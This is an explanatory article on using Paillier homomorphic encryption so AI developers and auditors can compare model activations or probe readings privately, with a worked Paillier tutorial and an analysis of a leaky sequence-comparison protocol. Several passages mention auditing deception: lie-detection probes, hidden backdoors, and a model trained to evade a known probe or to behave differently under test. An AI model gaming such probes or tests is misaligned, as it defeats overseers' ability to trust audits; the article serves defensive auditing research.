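# Comparing AI models under homomorphic encryption: what results from the Paillier cryptosystem do and do not carry over

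## What a developer and an auditor want to compare, and what each must hide

Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for computing on encrypted data without reading it. The owner of the key then decrypts the result. The Paillier cryptosystem, one of the simpler of these methods, lets one party add numbers that another party has encrypted, but not multiply two encrypted numbers together. Addition is enough for some useful comparisons. Researchers have used Paillier to let two parties measure how similar their private sequences are without sharing them, and have published running times for several key sizes.

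Companies that develop AI models and the outsiders who check those models face a problem much like that of comparing private sequences. The developer will not hand over its model. The auditor, which may be a research organisation, a government institute or a customer, wants to compare something inside that model with something of its own, and often has secrets to keep too. Whether the methods for private sequences carry over to models depends on what the two sides want to compare and what each must hide.

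### Weights, activations and outputs

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list on. A large model has billions of weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when the model is used. Activations are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output, and they change with every prompt. A language model finishes by computing a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at a time. Logits, probabilities and text are all outputs, but a chat user normally sees only the text.

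Anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the model. Activations reveal less, but they still carry a good deal of information about the model. Running the same prompt through the same weights yields the same activations, apart from small differences between machines and software settings, and different weights generally yield different activations.

### Why an auditor may need more than a chat interface

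In most outside testing, the auditor has only sent prompts and read the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. It distinguishes it from grey-box access, which adds some internals such as log-probabilities or some activations, and white-box access, which gives full access to activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights). Black-box testing can find dangerous capabilities before release at little risk to the developer. But auditors can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

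How much the extra access helps depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to do an auditor's job, varying what each network could see, how many queries it had and how large it was. One job was to catch a developer that tampers with its answers. The researchers took 1,500 small classifiers and mixed each one's honest responses with responses it had given to other inputs. They scored the auditor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random manipulated response above a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it had. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see the logit, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by a further 0.05 with the layer nearest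 the input. The design accounts for part of this, since the researchers chose false responses that would look plausible from outside.

A result on lie detection in language models matters more for encrypted comparison. Across four open-weight models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations reached an average score of 0.90. With the activations of a single layer, the auditor reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Goyal and colleagues had reduced each layer to 256 numbers per reply, so the improvement required only a small amount of extra data, which is desirable if every number has to be encrypted.

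More access does not always help. The average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were missing from the training data, and for some kinds more access lowered the score. In a third task, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, activations hardly helped because the outputs already show the difference. An auditor who asks for activations should be able to say which question requires them.

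### Why developers withhold internals, and what auditors hide in turn

Developers have reason to be careful about sharing anything beyond text. Charnock and colleagues explain that log-probabilities alone can be enough to work out details such as the width of a model's layers, and that activations and gradients make reverse engineering even easier, potentially allowing someone to recover weights. Developers can reduce the risk by offering an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the developers' own servers. Charnock and colleagues also mention cryptographic tools, but warn that these probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

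In the autumn of 2026 the industry mostly tried letting auditors in instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations in a secure on-site environment. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, one of the four, described a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

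According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. One of Reuters' sources said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Evaluators want full editorial control, one of the conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

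An encrypted comparison answers one question that both sides have agreed on in advance. Its attraction is that the developer's numbers never reach the auditor in readable form. It covers much less than a team on site, who can interview staff and follow up surprises. But both sides could repeat it often, which helps because models change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

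The auditor also has secrets, which proposals for access tend to leave out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines P_M as what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M as what the owner requires, with P_E and R_E defined the same way for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. The first overlap occurs because weights, activations and architecture are both sensitive and useful to an evaluator. The second occurs because evaluators want to hide their test questions and methods, while the developer wants assurance that they are staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch what they do.

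Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that detected the official test and behaved differently during it. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

### Three tasks

These interests combine in different ways, and the combination decides how hard the cryptography is. It is worth separating three tasks.

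| Task | Who knows the prompts | What the auditor brings | What has to happen under encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both parties | A model of its own, which it runs itself | The comparison of two finished sets of numbers |
| B | Only the auditor | Secret prompts | The developer's whole network, then any comparison |
| C | Both parties | A secret reference | The comparison of the developer's activations with the reference |

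In **Task A**, the developer and the auditor each run their own model on shared prompts, without encryption and on their own machines, and then compare the resulting activations or outputs. The natural use is to detect when a service is not running the model it is supposed to run. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which a provider advertises one model but answers some fraction of requests with a cheaper one. The auditor in that case has the advertised model's weights and can run it locally. An auditor that holds a copy of the version it examined could check in the same way whether the developer swapped versions between the test and the release.

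Checks on text alone are weak. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that models from the same family may differ only subtly, and that a provider can obscure the differences by changing the prompt or editing the response. Differences in activations should be harder to obscure, but even an honest provider's activations may not match the auditor's exactly, because the two may use different hardware or settings. *API-TAIL* warns against mistaking such legitimate choices for substitution. The auditor therefore needs a similarity measure that tolerates small differences. A digital fingerprint that changes completely when one digit changes would raise false alarms.

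In **Task B**, the auditor's prompts are also secret, usually because they come from a private benchmark. A model that has trained on the benchmark's questions will score too well on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models it tested. Some test sets also contain dangerous material, for instance on cyberattacks, that the auditor may not want to show anyone.

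In task A the developer runs its network normally, and encryption starts only after the network has finished. In task B the developer must not read the prompts, so every layer of the network, including the non-linear steps, has to work on encrypted numbers. Trask and colleagues avoided computing on encrypted numbers by putting the model and prompts together inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a chip whose memory the machine's operator cannot read.

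**Task C.** Both parties know the prompts, but the auditor wants to check the developer's activations against a secret reference. One such reference is a linear probe, a vector whose inner product with an activation (the sum of the products of their matching entries) indicates whether some property, such as lying, is present. If the developer knew the vector for a lying probe, it could train the model until the probe no longer detected lying, whether or not the model had stopped lying. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained were small neural networks rather than single vectors, so their scores do not show how well a linear probe would have done on the same replies.

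The reference can also be a set of activations that the auditor kept from an earlier audited version. The auditor then needs no working copy of the model and can use the stored activations to check later whether the model now in use still produces similar ones. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to show which version is under test, and that users get the same one, without revealing specific details about the model, so this is one of the more modest requests an auditor could make.

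### What encryption offers the two parties

Encryption turns a readable number, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. In public-key encryption, the owner creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt. An auditor could therefore publish a public key, and a developer could use it to encrypt numbers that only the auditor can decrypt. By itself, this only keeps the numbers hidden until the auditor decrypts them.

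Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Enc(a) denotes the ciphertext of a number a. In an additively homomorphic scheme such as Paillier, anyone who holds Enc(a) and Enc(b) can produce a valid ciphertext of a + b without learning a, b or the sum. Fully homomorphic schemes also support multiplication of encrypted numbers. Addition and multiplication together are enough to build any calculation, but these schemes require more computation.

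Such encryption can be used for secure two-party computation. Two parties hold private inputs x and y, agree on a function f, and follow a protocol (a fixed sequence of messages), after which one or both know f(x, y). The classic example, which Trask and colleagues also use, is the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other what they own. In task A, x and y would be two sets of activations and f a similarity score. In task C, y would be the probe.

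Protocols make assumptions about how the parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn all it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages or making up its input. Protocols that withstand only semi-honest parties are simpler and faster. Assuming semi-honest behaviour suits two organisations that broadly trust each other and want to avoid leaks. It is less suited to detecting a swapped model, because a provider that cheats its customers could also run the advertised model whenever an auditor asks for a comparison.

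The security level measures the strength of a key in bits. At a level of 128 bits, breaking the key takes about 2^128 steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps per second around ten trillion years. Each further bit doubles the work. The security level is different from the length of the key, which for Paillier is a much larger number.

A secure two-party protocol guarantees that a semi-honest party could have produced everything it sees during the protocol from its own input and the result it was due to receive. It learns nothing beyond what those two things imply, unless it can do the amount of work needed to break the protocol at the chosen security level. The result can still reveal something about the other party's input. A millionaire who owns five million and hears that the other is richer now knows that the other owns more than five million, even though the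 protocol has worked perfectly. A similarity score or a probe reading also reveals something, and how much depends on the function the two parties chose and how often they run it.

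## How Paillier encryption adds numbers it cannot read

In *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*, Paillier (1999) described an encryption scheme in which multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers they encrypt. All its arithmetic is modular. The expression a mod n means the remainder after dividing a by n, so 40 mod 35 is 5. Two numbers are inverses modulo n if their product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For example, 3 is the inverse of 12 modulo 35 because 12 × 3 = 36.

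Paillier plaintexts are numbers modulo n, and ciphertexts are numbers modulo n^2. The larger range leaves room for a random number that hides the plaintext.

### Making a key

The party that will decrypt picks two large primes, p and q, at random and multiplies them to get the modulus n. It also computes λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, and μ, the inverse of λ modulo n. It publishes n, which is all anyone needs in order to encrypt, and keeps p, q, λ and μ secret.

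The two primes should have the same number of bits. Otherwise one prime may divide the other minus 1, and then λ has no inverse modulo n. For instance, if p = 3 and q = 7, then n = 21 and λ = 6, which share the factor 3. NCC Group's *The Paillier Cryptosystem with Applications to Threshold ECDSA* (2023), a guide for programmers, explains that different plaintexts then can't be told apart in decryption. In this example, the key holder could not tell 1 from 8 or 15.

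Paillier's original public key contained a base g as well as n, and the key holder could choose g from a large set. Paillier proved that this choice does not affect how hard the scheme is to break. Damgård and Jurik's *A Generalisation, a Simplification and Some Applications...* (2001) therefore fixes g = n + 1, which reduces the public key to n alone and makes encryption faster.

### Encrypting

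To encrypt a number m between 0 and n − 1, the sender picks a random r below n that shares no factor with n, and computes

c = g^m × r^n mod n^2.

With g = n + 1, the first part is easy to work out. Multiplying out (1 + n)^m gives 1 + mn plus further terms that all contain n^2 or a higher power of n. Those terms leave no remainder modulo n^2, so the formula becomes

c = (1 + mn) × r^n mod n^2.

All the secrecy comes from the factor r^n, because anyone could recover m from 1 + mn by subtracting 1 and dividing by n. The sender must therefore keep r secret too. Someone who learns r can compute r^n, cancel it and read the plaintext without the private key.

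### Decrypting

The key holder first raises c to the power λ, which removes the random part. By Fermat's little theorem, r^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 modulo p, and r^(q−1) leaves a remainder of 1 modulo q. Since λ is a multiple of both exponents, r^λ equals 1 + tn for some whole number t. Raising that to the power n gives 1 + tn^2 plus terms with higher powers of n, so the random part becomes 1 modulo n^2 for any r.

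The same power turns the message part, 1 + mn, into 1 + mλn, again because the remaining terms contain n^2. The key holder then applies the function

L(u) = (u − 1) / n,

which gives mλ mod n. Multiplying by μ cancels λ and leaves m. In full,

m = L(c^λ mod n^2) × μ mod n.

Recovering an exponent from a modular power is usually very hard, and other encryption schemes rely on that difficulty. For powers of 1 + n, it takes only one subtraction and one division. Paillier's scheme uses these powers and hides the exponent with a random factor that only the key holder can remove.

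### Why multiplying ciphertexts adds plaintexts

Take a ciphertext of m1 made with r1 and a ciphertext of m2 made with r2. Their product is

(1 + m1 n)(1 + m2 n) × (r1 r2)^n mod n^2.

Multiplying out the two brackets gives 1 + (m1 + m2)n + m1 m2 n^2, and the last term disappears modulo n^2. The product of the two ciphertexts is therefore (1 + (m1 + m2)n) × (r1 r2)^n modulo n^2, which is the encryption of m1 + m2 with the random number r1 r2. The party multiplying the ciphertexts needs only n, and the key holder decrypts the result in the usual way to get m1 + m2 mod n.

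Addition also allows scalar multiplication, since multiplying a number by a known whole number k is the same as adding k copies of it. Raising a ciphertext of m to the power k gives (1 + kmn) × (r^k)^n, which is a ciphertext of km. A party that holds many ciphertexts and knows a weight for each can therefore compute a ciphertext of the weighted sum, such as an inner product with a linear probe, by raising each ciphertext to its weight and multiplying the results.

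### A worked example

Let p = 5 and q = 7. Then n = 35, n^2 = 1225, λ = 12 (the least common multiple of 4 and 6) and μ = 3.

To encrypt 3 with r = 2, the sender computes 1 + 3 × 35 = 106 and 2^35 mod 1225 = 18. Their product is 1908, which is 683 modulo 1225. To encrypt 4 with r = 3, the two factors are 141 and 607, and the ciphertext is 1062.

Someone who knows only that n is 35 can now multiply 683 by 1062 and reduce the result modulo 1225, which gives 146. To decrypt 146, the key holder computes 146^12 mod 1225 = 491, then L(491) = 490 / 35 = 14. Multiplying 14 by 3 gives 42, which reduces modulo 35 to 7, the sum of the plaintexts 3 and 4.

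The other operations work in the same way. In the table, Enc(3) is 683 and Enc(4) is 1062.

| Wanted | Calculation modulo 1225 | Resulting ciphertext | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4, both encrypted | 683 × 1062 | 146 | 7 |
| 3 + 2, with 2 known | 683 × (1 + 2 × 35) | 718 | 5 |
| 4 − 3, both encrypted | 1062 × the inverse of 683 | 1214 | 1 |
| 2 × 3, with 2 known | 683^2 | 989 | 6 |

Sums and products wrap around at n. Under this key, where n is 35, adding encryptions of 20 and 20 would give an encryption of 5 instead of 40. A real modulus has hundreds of digits, so ordinary sums are far too small to wrap around. Negative and fractional numbers first have to be converted to whole numbers from 0 to n − 1.

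### Why each encryption needs fresh randomness

Encrypting 3 again with r = 3 instead of r = 2 gives 642 instead of 683. In the toy scheme r can take 24 values, so every plaintext has 24 different ciphertexts. A real key allows so many values of r that two encryptions of the same value will practically never match.

Without this variation, anyone with the public key could read many messages. If an activation were rounded to one of 256 levels, an eavesdropper could encrypt all 256 values and look for a match. Repeated values in a sequence would also produce repeated ciphertexts.

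The sender has to pick a new r for each encryption. If two ciphertexts share an r, dividing one by the other cancels the random parts and leaves 1 + (m1 − m2)n, which lets anyone compute the difference between the plaintexts. NCC Group gives a similar case, in which the two random numbers are inverses of each other and multiplying the ciphertexts exposes the sum of the plaintexts.

Scalar multiplication needs similar care because it adds no randomness. OpenMined's *What is the Paillier cryptosystem?* notes that multiplying by 0 always produces the ciphertext 1 and multiplying by 1 leaves the ciphertext unchanged, so an observer can recognise both. Other small multipliers can be found by trial. For example, someone who sees 683 go in and 989 come out can square 683 and discover that the multiplier was 2. Multiplying the result by s^n for a fresh random s prevents this. Paillier called this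 step self-blinding. It amounts to adding an encrypted zero, so it changes the ciphertext but not the plaintext.

Self-blinding also matters when the result goes back to the key holder, who can recover both the plaintext and the random number in a ciphertext. If the developer encrypts its activations under its own key and the auditor returns a weighted sum, the random part of the result depends on the auditor's secret weights, and the developer could use it to check guesses about them. Multiplying the result by s^n for a fresh random s makes the random part independent of the weights, though the decrypted sum still depends on them.

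### The assumption behind the security

A number is an n-th residue modulo n^2 if it is the remainder of some n-th power. Every encryption of 0 is an n-th residue, because it consists of r^n alone, and no encryption of any other number is one. The decisional composite residuosity assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish random n-th residues from random numbers modulo n^2 when it does not know the factors of n. (Both kinds of number must share no factor with n.)

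Suppose an attacker knows that a ciphertext contains either 3 or 4. With an efficient algorithm for recognising n-th residues, the attacker could subtract 3 under encryption and test whether the result is an n-th residue. If it is, the plaintext was 3. Such an algorithm would therefore break the encryption. Paillier also proved the reverse, so the scheme is semantically secure if and only if no such algorithm exists. Semantic security means that a ciphertext gives an efficient attacker no useful information about which of two known messages it contains.

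Paillier also showed that, for a given modulus n, no ciphertext is much harder to decrypt than the others. An attacker who could decrypt random ciphertexts could decrypt any particular one by adding a random number to the encrypted value, blinding the ciphertext, decrypting the result and subtracting the random number. The scheme's strength therefore depends on the choice of n.

Anyone who factors n can compute λ and decrypt everything, so breaking Paillier encryption is at most as hard as factoring, and may be easier. Paillier ranked the relevant problems from hardest to easiest: factoring n, extracting n-th roots modulo n, decrypting, and recognising n-th residues. He seriously doubted that all four were equally hard. Three years later, in *Composite-Residuosity Based Cryptography* (2002), he called for more research on the last two because so little was known about them. In practice, people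 judge a Paillier key by how hard its modulus is to factor, and short moduli have been factored. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gave the two primes of an 896-bit modulus, found with the AI model Claude.

The proof covers an attacker who sees ciphertexts and can make more of them, but not one who can also get other ciphertexts decrypted. Such an attacker could add 1 to the number encrypted in the target ciphertext, have the altered version decrypted, and subtract 1 to recover the original number. NCC Group notes that every homomorphic scheme has this weakness, since it comes from the ability to compute on ciphertexts. A Paillier ciphertext also contains nothing that would show whether someone has altered it. A key holder should therefore decrypt only what the agreed protocol calls for, and needs some other way to check where a ciphertext came from.

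### Which operations are cheap

Adding two encrypted numbers takes one multiplication modulo n^2. Scalar multiplication takes more, depending on the length of the known number. The standard method squares the ciphertext once for each bit of that number and multiplies once more for roughly half of the bits. Multiplying by a small weight therefore takes little computation, while multiplying by a number as long as n takes about as much as an encryption.

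Encryption is slow because computing r^n takes about one and a half multiplications modulo n^2 for every bit of n, which comes to thousands for a key of realistic length. But r^n does not depend on the message, so a developer that expects to encrypt a million activations can compute a million values of r^n beforehand, use each once, and do only a little arithmetic when the activations arrive.

Decryption also needs a long exponentiation, but the key holder knows p and q, so it can do the calculation separately modulo p^2 and q^2, with smaller numbers and shorter exponents, and then combine the two answers. Paillier estimated the work by counting multiplications modulo n. With g set to 2, decryption done this way takes 1.5 multiplications per bit of the key, and encryption takes 10. Setting g to n + 1 eliminates about 4 of the 10. Encryption still takes more computation than decryption unless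 the sender has prepared the random parts in advance.

Ciphertexts are also large, each twice as long as n even if the plaintext is a single bit. Damgård and Jurik extended the scheme to higher powers of n, which makes the ciphertext nearly as short as the plaintext, but only when the plaintext is much longer than n. The extension therefore doesn't help when encrypting a single activation.

### What the scheme cannot do alone

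There is no known way to compute an encrypted product from two Paillier ciphertexts, or to square an encrypted number, without the private key or help from the party that holds it. Multiplying the ciphertexts adds the plaintexts, and scalar multiplication requires one of the numbers unencrypted. Raising one ciphertext to the power of the other multiplies the first plaintext by the second ciphertext instead of the second plaintext. In the toy example, where 683 encrypts 3 and 1062 encrypts 4, 683^1062 decrypts to 3 × 1062 mod 35, which is 1 instead of 12.

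*Privacy-preserving Scanpath Comparison for Pervasive Eye Tracking* (Ozdel, Bozkir and Kasneci, 2024) uses Paillier to compare recordings of eye movements, and lists division by a known number k among the operations Paillier supports. The paper multiplies the encrypted number a by the inverse of k modulo n and gives the result as a/k. This is correct only when k divides a exactly. Otherwise, the result is not a/k rounded to a whole number.

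Modulo 35, the inverse of 2 is 18. Dividing 6 by 2 therefore gives 6 × 18 = 108, which is 3 modulo 35, the same as in ordinary division. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 7 × 18 = 126, which is 21 modulo 35. This is the number that gives 7 when doubled modulo 35, not 3.5 or a rounded version of it. With a real key's modulus n, dividing 7 by 2 would give (n + 7)/2, a number hundreds of digits long.

The modular inverse can still undo an earlier multiplication. In the protocol of Ozdel and colleagues, one party disguises values by multiplying them by a random number and later uses its inverse to remove that number exactly. Averages do not need encrypted division, because the key holder can decrypt the sum and then divide. Division is difficult when the rounded quotient has to stay encrypted for a further step. Veugen (2014), in *Encrypted integer division and secure comparison*, explains that this requires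 an additional, relatively resource-intensive protocol between the two parties, and most of his solutions assume that both know the divisor. Dahl, Ning and Toft (2012), in *On Secure Two-party Integer Division*, designed protocols for the harder case in which the divisor is encrypted too.

Paillier does not let anyone without the private key compare two encrypted numbers or find their minimum. The size of a ciphertext does not indicate the size of its plaintext. In the worked example, 7 became 146 and 3 became 683. No public-key scheme could safely let everyone compare plaintexts, because anyone could then encrypt chosen numbers, compare them with a secret one and halve the range of possible values each time. Sixteen comparisons would reveal a 16-bit activation. Schemes that can also multiply encrypted numbers avoid this by keeping the result of the comparison encrypted.

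Choosing the smallest of several numbers requires comparisons, and so does replacing negative numbers with zero, as many neural networks do after each layer. To make these comparisons with Paillier, the party computing on the ciphertexts has to send something to the key holder for decryption. If the key holder is not supposed to learn the numbers, that party must disguise them first.

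## How two parties compare private sequences with Paillier

The usual way of comparing two sequences needs additions and minimums, and with Paillier one party can do the additions alone but not the minimums. Ozdel and colleagues wanted to compare scanpaths, the sequences of places where a person's eyes rest while looking at an image or video. Scanpaths can reveal health conditions and other private facts, so two hospitals might want to compare their patients' scanpaths without exchanging them. The researchers laid a 7 by 7 grid over each image and gave each square a letter, which turns a scanpath into a string of text. Most earlier work on private comparison deals with DNA, which is also a string of letters.

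### Edit distance and the Needleman-Wunsch table

Comparing strings position by position works badly if one of them has an extra letter near the start. *Leuvenshtein* (Legiest, D'Anvers et al., 2025) gives the example of abcdex and xabcde, which differ in all six positions although moving one letter makes them identical. Edit distance avoids this problem by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, which is two in this example.

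The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm computes a more general version, in which each kind of edit has its own cost and the cost of a substitution, S(a, b), can depend on the two letters. It fills in a table whose entry M(i, j) is the lowest cost of turning the first i letters of one string into the first j letters of the other. The top row and left column contain only insertions and deletions. Every other entry is

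M(i, j) = min{ M(i−1, j−1) + S(a_i, b_j), M(i−1, j) + c_del, M(i, j−1) + c_ins },

where c_del and c_ins are the costs of a deletion and an insertion. Rane and Sun (2010), in *Privacy Preserving String Comparisons Based on Levenshtein Distance*, use the strings FAST and FIRST as an example. With a cost of 1 for every edit and 0 for a match, the table is:

| | | F | I | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
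| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **F** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **A** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **S** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **T** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the cell where the two S's meet, the diagonal move gives 2 + 0 = 2, because the letters match. The move from the left gives 2 + 1 = 3, and the move from above gives 3 + 1 = 4. The entry is the smallest of these, 2. The bottom right entry is the distance between the full strings, which is also 2.

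Each cell takes three additions and one minimum, and two strings of 100 letters need 10,000 cells. The parties must also keep the table secret, because it contains the distance between every prefix of one string and every prefix of the other. A party that saw all of these distances could work out much of the other's string.

### Splitting the table between the two parties

Cryptographers usually call the two parties Alice and Bob. *Secure and Private Sequence Comparisons* (Atallah, Kerschbaum and Du, 2005) describes an early protocol for comparing their sequences, first presented in 2003. The protocol splits every entry in the table into two additive shares, one for each party, that sum to the entry. If the entry is 2, Alice might hold 917 and Bob −915, and neither share alone reveals anything about the 2.

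Alice and Bob can add shared values without exchanging messages, because each adds their own shares. Comparing two costs takes more work. If Alice's shares of the costs are a1 and a2, and Bob's are b1 and b2, then the first cost is at least as large as the second exactly when a1 − a2 ≥ b2 − b1. Alice can compute the left side alone and Bob the right side, so the comparison is an instance of the millionaires' problem, and they can use any protocol that solves it.

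Alice and Bob could still learn from the comparison which edit had the lowest cost, and therefore something about the letters. To prevent this, they first shuffle the costs. Alice encrypts her shares under her own key and sends them to Bob, who adds a random number to each, shuffles them and sends them back. He subtracts the same random numbers from his own shares and shuffles those in the same order, so each pair of shares still adds up to the same cost. They then repeat this with their roles reversed. Now neither of them knows the whole shuffle, so they can compare the costs and keep the smallest one in shares.

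Every cell needs at least one such exchange. If letters are numbered and the cost of a substitution is the difference between their numbers, Alice and Bob subtract the smaller number from the larger, which takes two more exchanges. For arbitrary costs, they use oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets Bob pick one item from Alice's list without her learning which one or him learning the others. Her list contains the cost for every letter Bob might have, disguised with a random number that becomes part of her share.

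Jha, Kruger and Shmatikov (2008), in *Towards Practical Privacy for Genomic Computation*, objected that the 2003 paper had no proof of security and that its protocol required too much computation even for very short strings. Rane and Sun also found a leak in the simpler form of the final comparison, which shows both parties whether any of the shuffled costs are equal. Running a full millionaires' protocol on every pair prevents this but requires more computation.

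### Keeping the table with one party

Ozdel and colleagues give Bob the whole table, encrypted under Alice's Paillier key. Bob does all the additions himself and goes back to Alice, who holds the key, for every minimum.

1. Alice creates a key and sends Bob the modulus n. For each letter of her string, she encrypts the cost of substituting every letter of the alphabet and sends Bob the results. With 100 letters and an alphabet of 52, that is 5,200 ciphertexts.
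2. Bob encrypts the top row and left column of the table.
3. He picks a cell at random from those whose three neighbours he has already filled. He adds the encrypted costs to get Enc(x1), Enc(x2) and Enc(x3), one for each way of reaching the cell. For the substitution, he looks up the entry for his own letter in Alice's list, so she never learns which one he used.
4. He masks the three costs, shuffles them and sends them to Alice.
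5. Alice decrypts them, picks the smallest masked number, encrypts it again with fresh randomness and returns it. Bob can't tell which of the three it was.
6. Bob removes the mask under encryption and enters the result in the table.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the table is full. Bob then sends the last entry to Alice, who decrypts it and tells him the distance.

Bob masks the costs in two steps. He first chooses between two options with equal probability. He either multiplies each cost by a random number ρ1, or multiplies each cost by ρ1 and subtracts the other two costs, so that x1 becomes ρ1 x1 − x2 − x3. In the second step, the affine step, he turns each result x′ into ρ2(x′ + δ1) + δ2, where ρ2, δ1 and δ2 are also random. He uses the same random numbers for all three costs in a cell and picks new ones for the next cell.

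Suppose the costs are 2, 3 and 4, as in the cell where the two S's meet, and Bob picks ρ1 = 4, δ1 = 7, ρ2 = 3 and δ2 = 11. Option 1 gives 8, 12 and 16, and the affine step turns these into 56, 68 and 80. Alice returns an encryption of 56. Bob subtracts 11, divides by 3, subtracts 7 and divides by 4, which leaves an encryption of 2. The divisions are exact, so inverses modulo n give the right results. With option 2, Alice would see 35, 50 and 65. Bob would undo the affine step on 35 to get 1, add the encrypted sum of the three costs to get 10, and divide by ρ1 + 1 = 5, which again leaves 2.

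Almost all the computation goes into finding the minimum. Alice decrypts three numbers and encrypts one, while Bob applies and removes the mask, which includes slow scalar multiplications by inverses that are usually as long as n. Each cell also requires a round trip over the network. The researchers ran both parties on one machine, so their running times leave out most of the network delay. With 10,000 cells and 50 milliseconds per round trip, that delay would add more than eight minutes.

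This still takes fewer messages than the 2003 protocol, which, by Ozdel and colleagues' count, runs a two-round minimum protocol three times per cell.

### What the key holder can learn from masked costs

Bob sees only ciphertexts, so unless he can break Paillier, he learns only the length of Alice's string and the final distance. The protection against Alice is weaker, because she decrypts three masked costs for every cell. Ozdel and colleagues argue that she can't recover the real costs because she has three equations with six unknowns. But equations with many solutions can still reveal something, as x + y = 10 gives the sum of x and y without determining either. The masked costs similarly reveal partial information about the real ones, a weakness the paper does not discuss.

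Option 2 turns x1 into ρ1 x1 − x2 − x3, which is the same as (ρ1 + 1)x1 − (x1 + x2 + x3). The sum in the second bracket is the same for all three costs. Both options therefore multiply every cost by one number and add another, and so does the affine step. What Alice decrypts is

y1 = a x1 + b, y2 = a x2 + b, y3 = a x3 + b,

where a and b are unknown to her but the same for all three. Subtracting one masked cost from another removes b, and dividing two such differences removes a:

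(y1 − y2) / (y1 − y3) = (x1 − x2) / (x1 − x3).

Alice can thus compute the ratio of the real differences whenever x1 and x3 differ. Equal costs also remain equal after masking. The shuffle hides which cost belongs to which edit, but she can still sort the three numbers and compare the gaps. Choosing randomly between the two options does not help, because both have the same form.

If every edit counts as 1, neighbouring entries in the table differ by at most 1, and Alice can see only four patterns among the three values: all three are equal, the two smallest are equal, the two largest are equal, or the three are evenly spaced. The pattern reveals at most two bits per cell, but that can be enough to tell two strings apart.

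Suppose Alice's string is AB, and she knows that Bob's is either AC or CB. Both have two letters and a distance of 1 from AB, so the result of the protocol should not help her tell which one he has. Bob always starts with the top left cell, since no other cell has all its neighbours filled. His second cell is either the one to its right or the one below it. The table shows the three costs in that second cell, which are the same whichever of the two he picks. The masked costs use option 1 and the same random numbers as before.

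| Bob's string | Distance from AB | Real costs, sorted | Masked costs, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 44, 56, 68 |
| CB | 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 56, 56, 68 |

Alice doesn't know the random numbers, but any valid choice of them gives evenly spaced costs for AC and a tie for CB. She can therefore work out from the second cell which string Bob has. This contradicts the paper's claim that the protocol discloses only the lengths of the scanpaths and their similarity.

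The size of a gap can also reveal information. In the first cell, the two largest costs are both 2, and the smallest is 0 if the first letters match and 1 if they differ. The masked gap is therefore 2a if they match and a if they differ, so an odd gap means that the first letters differ. If Bob's random multipliers are odd as often as even, differing first letters produce an odd gap about a quarter of the time.

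Ozdel and colleagues do not prove that Alice learns only what those results imply, and the example rules out such a proof for the protocol as they describe it. They count the orders in which Bob could have filled the table. For two strings of 20 letters, he chooses each of the 400 cells from an average of 6.8 available, and they multiply these choices to get about 2^1100 possible orders. The choice of masking option and the shuffles multiply the count further.

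Large counts like these can be misleading. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 2^88 possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers as puzzles by using the patterns that remain visible. Similarly, Alice only has to find which of Bob's possible strings best fits the patterns she sees, without guessing the entire order.

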